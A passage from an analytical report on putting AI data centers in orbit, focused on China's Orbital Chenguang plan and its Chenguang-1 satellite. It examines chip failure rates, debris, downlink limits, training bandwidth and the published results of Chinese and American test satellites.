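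China has some evidence from a satellite test. Li and colleagues, most of them at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, flew two Raspberry Pi computers and two of Huawei's small Atlas AI boards on the BUPT-1 satellite, at about 490 kilometers. Over several months they observed no errors from radiation, but overheating stopped tasks twice. They conclude that heat and energy limit computing in low orbit before radiation does.

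That is encouraging but a weak test for a large data center. At Google's rate, even a full-size TPU in a higher orbit would have only three or four silent errors in four to six months. Four much smaller computers could easily have none, or one that nobody noticed. Chenguang-1, which has carried a commercial server since July 2026, could provide better evidence from Orbital Chenguang itself.

### How many of 1,000 processors would still work?

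On the ground, technicians routinely replace failed chips. Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of the GPUs in a cluster fail each year in ways that require hands-on work. Forethought uses a higher rate, about 9 percent, derived from a Meta cluster of 16,384 GPUs that had 419 failures in 54 days. Counting all 419 failures would give 17 percent a year, so Forethought's rate presumably excludes failures outside the GPUs.

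If a fraction f of the working processors fails each year and nobody replaces them, 1,000 × (1 − f)⁵ remain after five years.

| Failures per year | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Needed at launch for 1,000 to remain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 970 | 913 | 859 | 1,165 |
| 6% | 940 | 831 | 734 | 1,363 |
| 9% | 910 | 754 | 624 | 1,603 |

These rates could be higher or lower in orbit. There is no dust or humidity, and an operator can run the chips hard before launch to weed out the weak ones. But launch shakes the hardware, passing in and out of Earth's shadow heats and cools it, and radiation adds new faults. A loose connector that a technician on the ground would push back in could make a working chip permanently unusable.

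The table also leaves out the loss of whole satellites. At a loss rate of 10 percent a year, which Turyshev uses as an illustration, 607 of 1,000 satellites would survive five years. If 6 percent of chips also failed each year, about 445 of every 1,000 processors would still be working.

### Spare chips

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest answer to failures. Nishball and colleagues assume 20 percent extra GPUs in orbit, compared with up to 5 percent on the ground. With 1,200 processors at launch, an operator that needs 1,000 would have enough for six years at an annual failure rate of 3 percent, but for less than three years at 6 percent and less than two at 9 percent.

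Spare chips need not add much weight, because the satellite needs no extra solar panels or radiators for them if they stay switched off until another chip fails. An operator could also let the number of working chips fall. Starlink-type solar panels lose about a third of their power in five years, so a satellite that started with just enough panels would have to switch off many of its chips by then anyway.

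Spares would worsen China's chip shortage, though. A 20 percent reserve for Orbital Chenguang's 16 planned data centers would require about 3.2 million more AI chips, more than twice the number of Ascend 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026.

### Old chips on long-lived platforms

Chips go out of date even if they never fail. Huxiu's *免费能源的代价，太空算力基础设施成本是地面17倍* (2026) contrasts AI servers, which companies replace after three to five years, with orbital platforms designed to last 10 to 20. A data center's building and power supply on the ground outlast several generations of servers, but the owner of a 15-year orbital platform would need to replace its servers twice or keep running very old ones.

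Turyshev's model accounts for chips aging relative to newer ones by assuming that the best chips on the ground gain 20 percent a year in performance per watt. A chip that matched the best at launch would deliver about 37 percent of the performance per watt of the best ground chips after five years and 14 percent after ten. In his example, this aging raises the penalty for a satellite's limited life from 1.27 to 1.93 times its basic cost.

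The mismatch disappears if the platform lasts only as long as its chips. Nishball and colleagues assume that platforms launched before 2032 will last five years and that later ones will last ten, thanks to better robots. Short-lived satellites can also use cheap solar cells. But the operator throws away working panels and radiators with the old chips, and has to keep paying for replacement satellites and launches.

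Replaceable modules would save much of that mass. In Turyshev's budget, servers with their packaging and cooling pipes weigh 3 to 20 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with about 40 for the whole satellite. Starcloud's containers follow this idea. But each new module would need a docking port that connects power, data and coolant, and a leak at the coolant connection could disable neighboring modules. The structure's solar panels would also have to last much longer than Starlink's, or there would be too little power for new servers.

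### Repair by software and by robot

Operators can already fix some problems from the ground. On the BUPT-2 satellite, Li and colleagues tested a system that sends only the changed parts of a program. A complete image-analysis package would take about two weeks of short radio contacts to upload, while a change to a tenth of its code takes seconds. If an update fails, the satellite automatically restores the old version in about 36 seconds. Operators can use these updates to repair faulty software or avoid using a damaged chip, but not to replace the chip.

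Robots can repair hardware in orbit when engineers plan for it. In 2011, controllers on the ground used the Canadian robot Dextre to replace a faulty circuit-breaker box on the International Space Station. The box was designed for easy replacement, and the station already had the robot and a spare. A satellite orbiting on its own has no replaceable parts, repair robot or spares unless its builder provides them.

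China has shown several of the necessary skills. It assembled its Tiangong space station from three large modules, using robotic arms and automatic docking. Its Yuxing-3 06 satellite carried out a simulated refueling with a flexible robotic arm, according to China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026). The company behind the satellite hopes to open a kind of repair shop for spacecraft.

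More ambitious machines exist only as plans. China National Radio reports that Zheng Wen's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is designing Nezha, a spacecraft with several arms that would fly to broken satellites and repair them. Zheng also imagines a computing spacecraft 4,000 meters on each side. Under Turyshev's assumptions, it could power about 3 gigawatts of computers if solar panels covered all of it.

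Orbital Chenguang's plan would require assembly on a scale that no country has attempted. With 100-kilowatt modules, completing all sixteen one-gigawatt data centers from 2031 to 2035 would take 88 dockings a day. The company hopes to master assembly by 2030, but China's Tiangong space station has only three modules. Larger modules would reduce the number of dockings, but each failed docking would put more computing capacity at risk.

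### Collisions at 700 to 800 kilometers

Orbital Chenguang has chosen a crowded part of space. Nishball and colleagues report that most sun-synchronous traffic flies between 600 and 800 kilometers. These orbits cross near the poles, where satellites can approach each other at several kilometers per second. The region also contains wreckage from two of the worst debris-producing events in spaceflight. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at about 860 kilometers in a 2007 weapons test, and an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 kilometers in 2009.

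Forethought considers the danger from debris to each satellite modest. It cites Starlink's record of no confirmed debris failures in about 27,000 satellite-years, helped by more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year. It adds that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the number of orbital data centers.

Starlink's record is less reassuring for a large data center. Even if every Starlink satellite had 105 square meters of panels, the fleet's total exposure would equal that of 2.8 million square meters of panels in orbit for one year. A one-gigawatt data center with 5.6 square kilometers of panels would accumulate twice that exposure in its first year, in an orbit with more debris than Starlink's. A small hole may destroy only a few solar cells, but a hole in a radiator can drain its coolant. The risk to each satellite also grows if operators put thousands more into the same crossing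 orbits and lose control of some.

The rocket that launched Chenguang-1 also carried Gande-1 01, China's first commercial satellite dedicated to monitoring space debris, Yicai reports. The satellite has one camera for wide surveys and another for closer measurements, and should help build a catalog of small fragments.

### Disposing of dead satellites

At 750 kilometers, the air is so thin that a dead satellite stays in orbit for decades or longer. A rough drag calculation, assuming average solar activity, gives more than a century for a compact satellite. A tumbling computer satellite with huge panels might come down in one to two decades because it experiences more drag, but it could not steer to avoid collisions during that time.

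Working satellites can bring themselves down. Lowering a four-tonne satellite from 750 to 300 kilometers, where drag soon pulls it down, takes about 70 kilograms of propellant with typical electric thrusters. Steering it into an empty stretch of ocean with chemical thrusters takes about 350 kilograms. Turyshev's mass budget allows 80 to 500 kilograms for all the propulsion on a satellite of that size, so disposal can fit within the budget but uses much of it.

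Keeping the thrusters, computer and radio working until the end is harder. If 95 percent of the 10,000 satellites needed for a gigawatt disposed of themselves, 500 would remain as debris. At 16 gigawatts, each generation would leave about 8,000 dead satellites, more than four times as many as China has in orbit today. Docking the satellites together would leave fewer objects, but if a whole data center lost control, its owner would have to take apart a derelict of about 40,000 tonnes.

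## Which computing jobs suit satellites?

Satellites are best at processing data they gather themselves, because they can send down a short result instead of a huge image. They could also answer text questions from the ground, which need little bandwidth. Training large models is a poor fit, since today's laser links carry far too little data between satellites. Orbital Chenguang plans sixteen data centers, but processing data from all the world's remote-sensing satellites would probably fill no more than one of them.

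### The downlink bottleneck

A satellite can send little data by radio in the few minutes it is in contact with a ground station. At 100 megabits per second, it can send at most 4.39 gigabytes in a six-minute contact, according to *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024). Eight such contacts a day, the most that Yang's 2025 report mentions, would total about 35 gigabytes.

Lasers are much faster. In January 2026 a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute doubled the speed of its AIRSAT-02 satellite's laser link to 120 gigabits per second by changing the software, Huxiu reported in September. The longest connection lasted 108 seconds and carried nearly 1,600 gigabytes. But a satellite that produced 0.1 petabyte a day would need 63 such connections daily, all through clear skies.

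That 0.1 petabyte, an estimate by Li Chao of Zhejiang Lab, looks high for a typical satellite. *OrbitChain* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the output of one of Europe's Sentinel-2 imaging satellites at 2.7 terabytes a day, a thirty-seventh of Li Chao's figure. According to the paper, the satellite's ground stations can receive only 1 terabyte a day, which delays some images by up to 30 days. Such delays seem inconsistent with the European Space Agency's normal practice of publishing Sentinel-2 images within about a day. The satellite compresses its images two- to threefold before sending them, which may explain most of the gap between its output and what the ground stations can receive.

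The same team simulated five constellations over 24 hours, with ten ground stations. More than half of the waits between contacts with a station lasted at least an hour, and no constellation could send down all its remaining data even after discarding half. But the team placed the stations in the most populated areas. According to *Trabant* (2025), a paper on sharing satellite computers, operators usually build them near the poles because a satellite in a polar orbit can reach a station there on every lap. So more polar stations would shorten the waits without any computing in orbit.

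Extra ground stations would not be enough for the most ambitious imaging plans. Bleier, Mubarik and colleagues calculate in *Space Microdatacenters* (2023) that imaging the whole Earth at fine resolution would produce tens of terabits per second. KSat, a large ground-station company, has 270 antennas. If each received one 220-megabit-per-second channel, a typical rate for small imaging satellites, the network would handle about 0.06 terabits per second.

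### What filtering saves and what it can lose

The simplest filter throws away cloudy pictures. The European satellite Φ-Sat-1 showed that a small neural network could recognize them before transmission, according to *Orbit-AWARE* (2026). Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth, and *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) reports that such filters can cut the number of images sent down by up to about 67 percent. Denby, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2023) built a more selective system, Kodan, which adapts its analysis to the type of terrain. It nearly doubled the share of transmitted data that was valuable.

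A satellite can send far less data when its users need only the results of the analysis, not the images. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes a ship detector that can send one 65-bit record per vessel, giving its position, type and a confidence score. That is less data than two pixels of the original image. But people on the ground then have no picture to check, so the paper also tests sending small image crops around each ship.

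A false alarm wastes a little bandwidth, but if the detector misses a ship and the satellite deletes the image, the record of that ship is lost for good. The researchers therefore lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 when estimating what to send, so that it would keep more doubtful objects. *Orbit-AWARE* describes a longer-term danger: an unreliable filter can also discard the images that engineers would need to analyze and retrain it.

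If a satellite compresses its images and sends them down, scientists can search the restored images for something new years later, which they can't do with a list of ships. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh say their DeepSpace system can shrink images more than 100-fold on board, after which software on the ground restores the detail. Bleier and colleagues found that methods that preserve every pixel shrink ordinary color images less than fourfold. Restored detail is partly a model's estimate, so it may be unreliable for small or unusual objects.

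### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Li Chao's April 2026 claim that up to 90 percent of satellite data is lost can be traced to his own laboratory, Zhejiang Lab. On May 24, 2025, ten days after the lab's first satellites launched, Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025) reported that less than one-tenth of valid satellite data can reach the ground. The article was based on interviews with the lab's experts and gave no source for the figure.

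The wording has shifted since then. In June 2026 China Daily quoted the lab's director, Wang Jian, as saying nearly 90 percent of data is discarded before it reaches the ground. A month later Li told EHangzhou that less than 10 percent can be "effectively used". The rest could include data that reaches the ground but nobody analyzes. None of these statements comes with a measurement, and the lab has an interest in the figure because its constellation is meant to solve the problem.

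*Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) gives an even more extreme figure for the share of data received, only 2 percent, and cites two earlier studies for it. One of them, the Kodan paper, covers satellites that send down megabytes or gigabytes per pass. A satellite with a 120-gigabit laser would send down much more.

Any such percentage of raw data also overstates what users lose. Clouds hide part of the surface, and about 70 percent of the planet is ocean, which Planet's Dove satellites do not photograph. A satellite could therefore discard most of its raw images and still deliver nearly everything its customers want.

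### Three-Body's first twelve satellites

A Long March 2D rocket launched the Three-Body constellation's first 12 satellites on May 14, 2025. Together they can perform 5,000 trillion operations a second. By February 2026 the lab had 10 AI models running on them, two of which had 8 billion parameters, according to the Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*. The lab had 20 models by July. Engineers had also linked six of the satellites, and software manages their computing and storage as a single pool.

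The best result so far comes from astronomy. Two of the satellites carry detectors for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from collapsing stars and colliding neutron stars. An onboard model classifies the bursts with 99 percent accuracy. According to Huxiu, the model cut the data some tasks send to Earth each day from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes, roughly 10,000-fold, and cut processing time from hours to seconds.

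Speed matters more than saved bandwidth here. A single radio contact could have carried a few hundred megabytes, but a burst fades quickly, and other telescopes have to turn toward it before it does. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many bursts the detectors miss altogether.

The evidence from images of the ground is more limited. In November 2025, one of the large models surveyed 189 square kilometers of northwestern China and identified stadiums and bridges despite heavy snow. A single Sentinel-2 image, 110 kilometers on each side, covers 64 times that area. The Hangzhou government's account gives no error rate for the survey.

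The constellation is also growing more slowly than planned. In May 2025 the lab expected to have over 50 satellites by the end of that year, but it still had 12 in July 2026. It now plans about 100 by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032.

### A computing cloud with 100 users

Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications runs a computing cloud on its Tiansuan satellites. Xinhua reports that the network has 16 satellites and seven ground stations. One automated service lets researchers submit a program, watch it run in orbit and receive the results, so staff have less to arrange by hand for each experiment.

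More than 100 users had run hundreds of tasks on the service by the end of August 2026, according to Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026). A popular chatbot handles more requests than that in a second. The university calls the service experimental, and this low usage fits that description.

The university also reports 10 tokens per joule for language models on Chinese hardware. At that rate, a one-kilowatt computer would generate 10,000 tokens a second. But the efficiency depends heavily on the model, which Global Times does not name. A model that uses a billion parameters per token needs roughly a thousandth of the computing of one that uses a trillion, so the figure can't show whether computing is more efficient in orbit or on the ground.

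### Testing "real-time" and "wide coverage"

The officials' claim of real-time processing is true of only part of the job. To warn of a forest fire, a satellite has to pass over it, analyze the picture and deliver the warning. Computing on board doesn't shorten the wait for the satellite to pass over, but it speeds up the analysis and makes delivery easier, because a short message can travel through a relay satellite or a slow radio link. Bleier and colleagues report that a computer on the International Space Station cut the time to analyze astronauts' DNA from 12 hours, most of them spent sending data to Earth, to 6 minutes.

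But a satellite still has to pass over a place to photograph it. Li Chao estimates that about 1,000 satellites could revisit any point on Earth roughly every three minutes. With 12, a fire could burn for hours before one flies over. Xie Lina's promise of warnings in seconds therefore makes sense only if she is counting from when the satellite takes the picture.

Wide coverage is further off. Global Times reports that the university cloud's "service coverage" has passed 10 percent, but does not explain whether this means area, time or something else.

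A dawn-dusk orbit makes coverage harder. At an altitude of 750 kilometers, a satellite is in view from about 5 percent of the Earth's surface, and one in this orbit passes over most places around sunrise or sunset. A user near the equator at noon never has one in view, so requests would have to go through relay satellites or distant ground stations. Many camera satellites pass overhead in mid-morning, when the light is better, so they would often need relays to reach the computers too. Orbital Chenguang's planned relay satellites could provide these connections.

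### Text, video and training data

Serving ground users requires a much faster uplink than most observation satellites have. These satellites can usually receive only tens to hundreds of kilobits per second, according to *Trabant*, because operators send them little except commands. At 100 kilobits per second, uploading an 8-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 180 hours of contact, or more than four months at 80 minutes of contact a day.

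A faster link makes it practical to run language models in orbit. In January 2026, ADAspace, also known as GuoXing Aerospace, said it had uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 language model and run it entirely in orbit, according to China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026).

Different jobs need very different amounts of bandwidth. The table gives rough estimates for a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computers, assuming video takes 5 megabits per second.

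| Job | Assumption | Traffic with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 10 tokens per joule, 4 bytes per token | 0.03 gigabits per second |
| Generating video | 100 chips, each needing a minute to make 10 seconds of video | 0.08 gigabits per second |
| Analyzing live video | 20 watts of computing per camera | 25 gigabits per second |

The text for a gigawatt of such satellites would total about 320 gigabits per second, which three links like AIRSAT-02's could carry if they ran continuously. Long documents sent up with the questions could multiply that by ten or more, which would still be manageable. Analyzing live video would take more than 2,000 such links, while a computer near the camera can do the same work without using any.

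Uploading the training data is also easy. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, enough to train a large model, take up about 60 terabytes, which a 120-gigabit-per-second link could upload in just over an hour. The difficulty is in sending data between the chips during training.

### The network that training needs

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of similar power. In his example, each rack or satellite holds a full copy of a trillion-parameter model and trains it on different text. After every step, all 8,000 must average their corrections before continuing.

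On the ground, each rack has 72 links that connect it to every other rack through a few layers of switches. In orbit, each satellite points lasers only at its nearest neighbors, four in a flat grid or six in a cube, so data for a distant satellite has to pass through many others. Van Berkel measures each network by its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can flow between one half of the machine and the other.

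| | Racks on the ground | Satellites in a flat grid | Satellites in a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per rack or satellite | 72 | 4 | 6 |
| Speed of each link | 100 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

Van Berkel's formulas for the bandwidth are:

- ground: ½ × N × W × B
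- flat grid: 2 × √N × B
- cube: 2 × N^(2/3) × B

N is the number of racks or satellites, W is the number of links per rack, and B is the speed of each link. Multiplying N by eight multiplies the ground network's bandwidth by eight, but the cube's by only four.

Training performs about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and the machines must exchange about 12 bytes per parameter after each step. With a million tokens per step, training performs 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. The ground center performs about 2,000 quintillion useful operations per second, so it needs 4,000 terabytes per second, well within its limit. The cube's 10 terabytes per second would support only 5 quintillion operations per second, 1/400 of the ground center's rate, and the flat grid would support about 1/1,800 of that rate.

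Van Berkel calls his model crude, and its assumption about the number of tokens per training step is harsh. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with up to 16 million tokens per step. Using that figure would shrink the cube's disadvantage from 400 times to 25. The 10-terabit links that Google's team wants would be 100 times faster than the lasers in the table. Together, the two changes would remove the bandwidth limit, though the long delays would remain. Engineers could also synchronize less often by using DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their results, but most tests have used models far smaller than the leading ones.

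Because the fastest laser links work only over short distances, van Berkel's satellites would fly a few hundred meters apart. They would have to keep 32,000 to 48,000 beams on target, avoid shading one another and route data around failed satellites. Debris from one collision could also hit the next satellite. Putting eight times as much computing into each satellite would not help. The same total computing would then fit in a cube with 10 satellites on each side instead of 20, but the smaller cube would have only a quarter as many links across its middle. Van Berkel considers cost-effective training of leading models in orbit "not credible" within two to three years and thinks even ten years is optimistic.

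If Orbital Chenguang can assemble its docked modules in orbit, they would suit training better than a swarm of satellites, because cables could replace laser links.

Inference mostly avoids the problem. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks can serve a trillion-parameter model to many users, and he expects more efficient chips to let a single satellite do that work. Such a satellite would need no fast links to its neighbors, and how fast it ran the model would depend mainly on its memory.

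### A rule for choosing where to compute

Thummala and Falco (2025), in *When to compute in space*, offer a general method for deciding where a job should run. An engineer first rules out any location that misses a hard limit, such as a maximum delay. Each remaining location gets a score:

score = Σ(w × s) / Σw − λ × (1 − φ)

Here s is a location's rating from 0 to 1 on one measure, such as energy use or reliability, and w is the weight of that measure. The last term is a penalty for missing data, where φ is the share of the total weight for which data exist and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

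The paper's first example is software that looks for signs of hacking on a spacecraft and has to respond within 250 milliseconds. The spacecraft's own computer takes 90 milliseconds and an orbital data center takes 180. A data center on the ground takes 320 and a ground station takes 600, so both are too slow. Of the two remaining options, the orbital data center scores 0.745 and the onboard computer 0.742.

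That result looks like an error. Before the penalty, the onboard computer leads by 0.806 to 0.801. Both locations have data for the same eight measures, so the penalty should be the same for both and the onboard computer should stay ahead. The input numbers are illustrative, but the example still shows that a strict time limit can rule out computing on the ground without making a separate orbital data center necessary.

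Thummala and Falco also apply the rule to AI training, again with hypothetical numbers. Training on the ground scores higher, 0.784 to 0.675, even though they assume that training costs less in orbit.

### Complement or replacement?

Chen and colleagues suggest starting with customers with a pressing need, in areas such as defense imaging, polar monitoring and future 6G networks. They see orbital computing as a complement to data centers on the ground, and write in their article's English abstract that the core value of space computing "does not lie in replacing ground data centers".

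They are right about the wait for a satellite's next pass, but their figure of hundreds of milliseconds for the signal's travel time is much too high for a direct link to low orbit. A signal from a satellite 750 kilometers up arrives in about 11 milliseconds, even when the satellite is on the horizon.

Elsewhere, the article describes a more ambitious plan for space computing that includes a "central cloud" for training large models, and it presents China's gigawatt goals favorably. Those goals are hard to justify by satellite data processing alone. Bleier and colleagues found that one 4-kilowatt computing satellite could handle most of the ten image-analysis tasks they studied for a constellation of 64 satellites. Li Chao expects more than 3,000 remote-sensing satellites by 2032. At the same ratio, 3,000 satellites would need about 190 kilowatts of computing, slightly less than Orbital Chenguang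 plans for its first phase.

Li's own estimate is much higher, about 100,000 servers. At the one kilowatt typical of an ordinary server, they would draw 100 megawatts. If he meant AI servers that use 10 kilowatts each, they would draw a gigawatt, enough to fill one of the company's sixteen data centers.

The other fifteen would have to serve users on the ground. Ships, polar stations and disaster zones are too few to need gigawatts, so most of the demand would have to come from cities with good networks, where Chen and colleagues expect ground data centers to keep their cost advantage. Chatbot users there would hardly notice a few dozen extra milliseconds of delay, but Orbital Chenguang would have to win them on price.

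## What have Chinese satellites and their rivals shown so far?

Orbital Chenguang's first satellite, Chenguang-1, ran several AI models within four months of its launch. It can draw up to 6 kilowatts, about six times as much as the test satellites that Starcloud and Google have flown. But by early December 2026 its operators had not published the measurements that would show whether the design can scale to 200 kilowatts, let alone a gigawatt. SpaceX, which has the largest plans, has not yet launched a computing satellite.

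### A late launch

The satellite was first due to launch around the end of 2025 but missed that date. In June 2026 Shanghai Securities News reported that it was finished and due to fly in the first half of the year. A Kinetica-1 rocket launched it from Jiuquan, in the Gobi desert, at 7:33 am Beijing time on July 24, along with four other satellites.

Fu reports that Orbital Chenguang designed Chenguang-1 and the manufacturer Spacety built it. Spacety names its satellites Tianyi, so the launch log Space Launch Now (2026) lists Chenguang-1 as Tianyi-48. Besides its server, the satellite carries a small camera, a laser terminal, concentrator solar cells and a flexible graphene radiator.

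Another satellite on the same launch, Jitianxing A-04, came from Zhejiang Lab, which runs the Three-Body constellation. *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026) reports that the satellite is testing how well Chinese-made graphics processors work in space. This matters because China has limited access to Nvidia's chips. Chenguang-1's operators have not said who made the chips in its server.

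### Is it in a dawn-dusk orbit?

The satellite is almost certainly in a dawn-dusk orbit. Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) reports such an orbit, more than 700 kilometers up. Launch logs list it only as "sun-synchronous", which could also mean an orbit that crosses the equator at mid-morning, but the launch time makes that unlikely. The *Informational guide on the launch of the "Kinetica 1" launch vehicle*, from Ukraine's space agency center, gives liftoff as 23:33 UTC, which was about 6:15 am solar time at Jiuquan. Changing the plane of an orbit takes a lot of fuel, so a satellite launched at that hour normally stays close to the line between day and night.

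Beijing Daily also reports sunlight 24 hours a day, which is true for only part of the year. Rockets from Jiuquan normally fly south to reach such orbits. If this one did, Chenguang-1 crosses the equator northbound at around 6 pm local time and has its eclipse season around June. At 750 kilometers, the 2026 season would have ended about a week after launch. In that case, the satellite did nearly all its tests in constant sunlight, and its batteries and radiator won't go through a full eclipse season until about mid-May 2027.

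### An eight-card server

The server has eight accelerator cards, according to Beijing Daily. Beijing Youth Daily gives their combined speed as 25,000 TOPS in INT4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Speed usually halves with 8-bit numbers, so the server would reach about 12,500 TOPS, at most a fortieth of the speed of van Berkel's 120-kilowatt ground rack.

Cheng Bin, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, told Beijing Daily that Chenguang-1 is far from matching the thousands of processor cards in a ground data center. He called the satellite a basic building block of a data center, able to hold conversations, process text and do computing for other satellites. The same article reports that Beijing added 22,000 petaflops of AI computing on the ground in the first half of 2026, or about 120 petaflops a day, which is nearly five times Chenguang-1's capacity. The satellite's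 figure is based on calculations with shorter numbers, so adjusting for that would make the gap larger.

Orbital Chenguang is targeting 5,000 TOPS per kilowatt for its first constellation, and Chenguang-1 already has about 4,200 per kilowatt of maximum power. The target is probably in INT4, like Chenguang-1's figure, which would make it about half as demanding as it looks next to 8-bit figures for ground hardware.

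### Higher voltage and a graphene radiator

On November 27, Zhang Shancong said the satellite distributes power at 270 volts, the highest of any spacecraft in orbit, according to Beijing News' *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展* (2026). At that voltage, 6 kilowatts takes a current of 22 amperes. At 28 volts, which is common on small satellites, it would take 214 amperes, and the cables would have to be much thicker to avoid wasting power as heat. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need 370 amperes even at 270 volts, so it is useful to test high-voltage distribution early. However, high voltages can cause sparks in the thin, electrically charged gas around a satellite.

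The concentrator solar array needs a longer test. Boeing used mirrors to reflect extra sunlight onto the solar panels of some communications satellites launched from 1999, but the mirrors gradually fogged and reduced the satellites' power. A four-month test may be too short to reveal a problem like that.

Zhang said the graphene radiator can shed 500 watts per square meter, so shedding 6 kilowatts would take 12 square meters. Ordinary radiators can already match that rate, so any advance would have to be in weight or folded size, but Zhang gave no figure for the film's mass.

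### The November announcement

The institute that controls Orbital Chenguang announced on November 27 that the satellite had finished its planned tests and would now run experiments for universities, research institutes and companies. Engineers had tested the power, computing and cooling systems as well as the basic spacecraft. The satellite had run four specialist models and two general ones. Its tasks included inference, training and exchanging data with the ground, but the institute did not say how large the models were or what the training involved.

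Beijing News names three users: China Mobile's research institute, the Xi'an company Zhongke Tianta and Changsha's Tianyi institute. The Tianyi institute has the same Chinese name as Spacety, which built the satellite, so its use is weak evidence of outside demand.

Cai Yongxiang, an official at Beijing's science commission, said the city had two test platforms in orbit, which had run ten models and opened to more than 100 users, Beijing Youth Daily reports. The platform other than Chenguang-1 is probably the university computing cloud on the Tiansuan satellites. That cloud had over 100 users of its own by August, so Chenguang-1 may have only a handful.

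The institute also released SUICE V0.1, a language model that can answer questions about satellite images, count objects in them and spot changes. The announcement did not say that SUICE had run on the satellite, though it would be an obvious tool for processing space data. Yan Zhaoyu of Baidu's cloud business praised the model as a new path for AI. Baidu's venture arm had invested in Orbital Chenguang in June.

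The consortium behind the project grew from 24 members to 54, adding companies in areas such as satellite manufacturing, launch and operations. Zhang said that in 2027 they would speed up work on a second-generation test satellite and on power, cooling and assembly in orbit.

### What the operators have not published

People's Daily reported the results again on December 5, without any new measurements. The operators had still not published:

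- how long the satellite can sustain 6 kilowatts, and how much of that reaches the server;
- how hot the chips and the radiator get;
- how often radiation caused errors or crashes;
- the efficiency of the solar array and the mass of the radiator;
- how fast the models ran, and how accurate their answers were.

The error count would be especially useful. If the eight cards were as sensitive as Google's TPU and ran continuously behind a centimeter of aluminum, they should have produced about 50 wrong results with no error signal by November 27, and about 19 memory errors that they could detect but not correct. A much lower count would be encouraging for the use of commercial chips in orbit, provided that the engineers had a way to notice the unsignaled errors, while a much higher one would suggest adding shielding before building a constellation.

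Beijing News describes a modest aim for the satellite: revealing problems through use and helping engineers design later test satellites. The newspaper also says the industry is still exploring which technical route to take.

### From 6 kilowatts to a gigawatt

The technology site DoNews went further, claiming the satellite had shown that centralized data centers of the hundred-kilowatt class are feasible. According to a note under the article, an AI model generated the text. The fuller reports in Beijing News and Beijing Youth Daily don't include this claim, and the evidence doesn't support it.

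Chenguang-1 has tested some of the parts that a 100-kilowatt data center would need, at about a seventeenth of the power. The remaining difficulty comes from size. Larger panels and radiators bend and sway more, which makes them harder to point, and they are more likely to be hit by debris. Heat also has to travel farther from the chips. Later stages of the Beijing plan depend on modules that dock and share power, which Chenguang-1 couldn't test because it had nothing to dock with.

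| Stage | Planned date | Power | Chenguang-1s needed for the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenguang-1 | launched July 2026 | 6 kW maximum | 1 |
| First constellation | by 2027 | 200 kW | 34 |
| One large data center | 2031–2035 | 1 GW | about 167,000 |
| All sixteen | 2031–2035 | 16 GW | about 2.7 million |

The first constellation looks likely to miss its deadline of the end of 2027, because the only satellite Zhang mentioned for that year is another test satellite, which his institute is still developing. To get from 6 kilowatts in 2026 to one gigawatt in 2035, the company would have to nearly quadruple its power in orbit every year.

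### Three funding rounds before the first flight

After the April round and its credit lines, Orbital Chenguang raised money twice more before the satellite launched, according to Shanghai Securities News. The newspaper doesn't give the amount of either round.

The May investors were all public or closely tied to the city: Beijing's AI fund, its fund for commercial space and low-altitude flight, a venture fund of the Capital Science and Technology Development Group, and a fund from Zhongguancun Science City, the capital's technology district. In June the company added as investors Baidu Ventures, Guoke Investment, Addor Capital, Huaqiang Capital, Feitu Ventures, Gongrong Shunxi and Jianxin Beijing.

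Shanghai Securities News notes that three funding rounds in three months is unusually fast for the industry. All three came before July 24, and none of the investors had seen any results from orbit, so the rounds show confidence in the plan and its political backing.

### What American companies have flown

The three test satellites from Orbital Chenguang, Starcloud and Google have about 8 kilowatts of power between them, a fifteenth of what one current AI rack on the ground uses.

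| Company | In orbit by early December 2026 | Next step | Long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | One satellite, 6 kW maximum | Second test satellite, in development in 2027 | Sixteen 1 GW data centers |
| Starcloud | One satellite, about 1 kW | Two 8 kW satellites in 2027 | 88,000 satellites, 20 GW |
| Google | One satellite, about 1 kW | Two linked satellites in 2027 | Large clusters, no date |
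| SpaceX | No computing satellites | First Starmind satellite in 2027, 150 kW | Up to a million satellites |

**Starcloud** has been operating in orbit the longest. Its satellite, launched in November 2025, carries an Nvidia H100, the first GPU of the kind used in large data centers to reach space. The company says it trained one model there, fine-tuned another and ran a version of Google's Gemini (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). An H100 is rated at roughly 2,000 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, so on paper Chenguang-1's server is about six times as fast.

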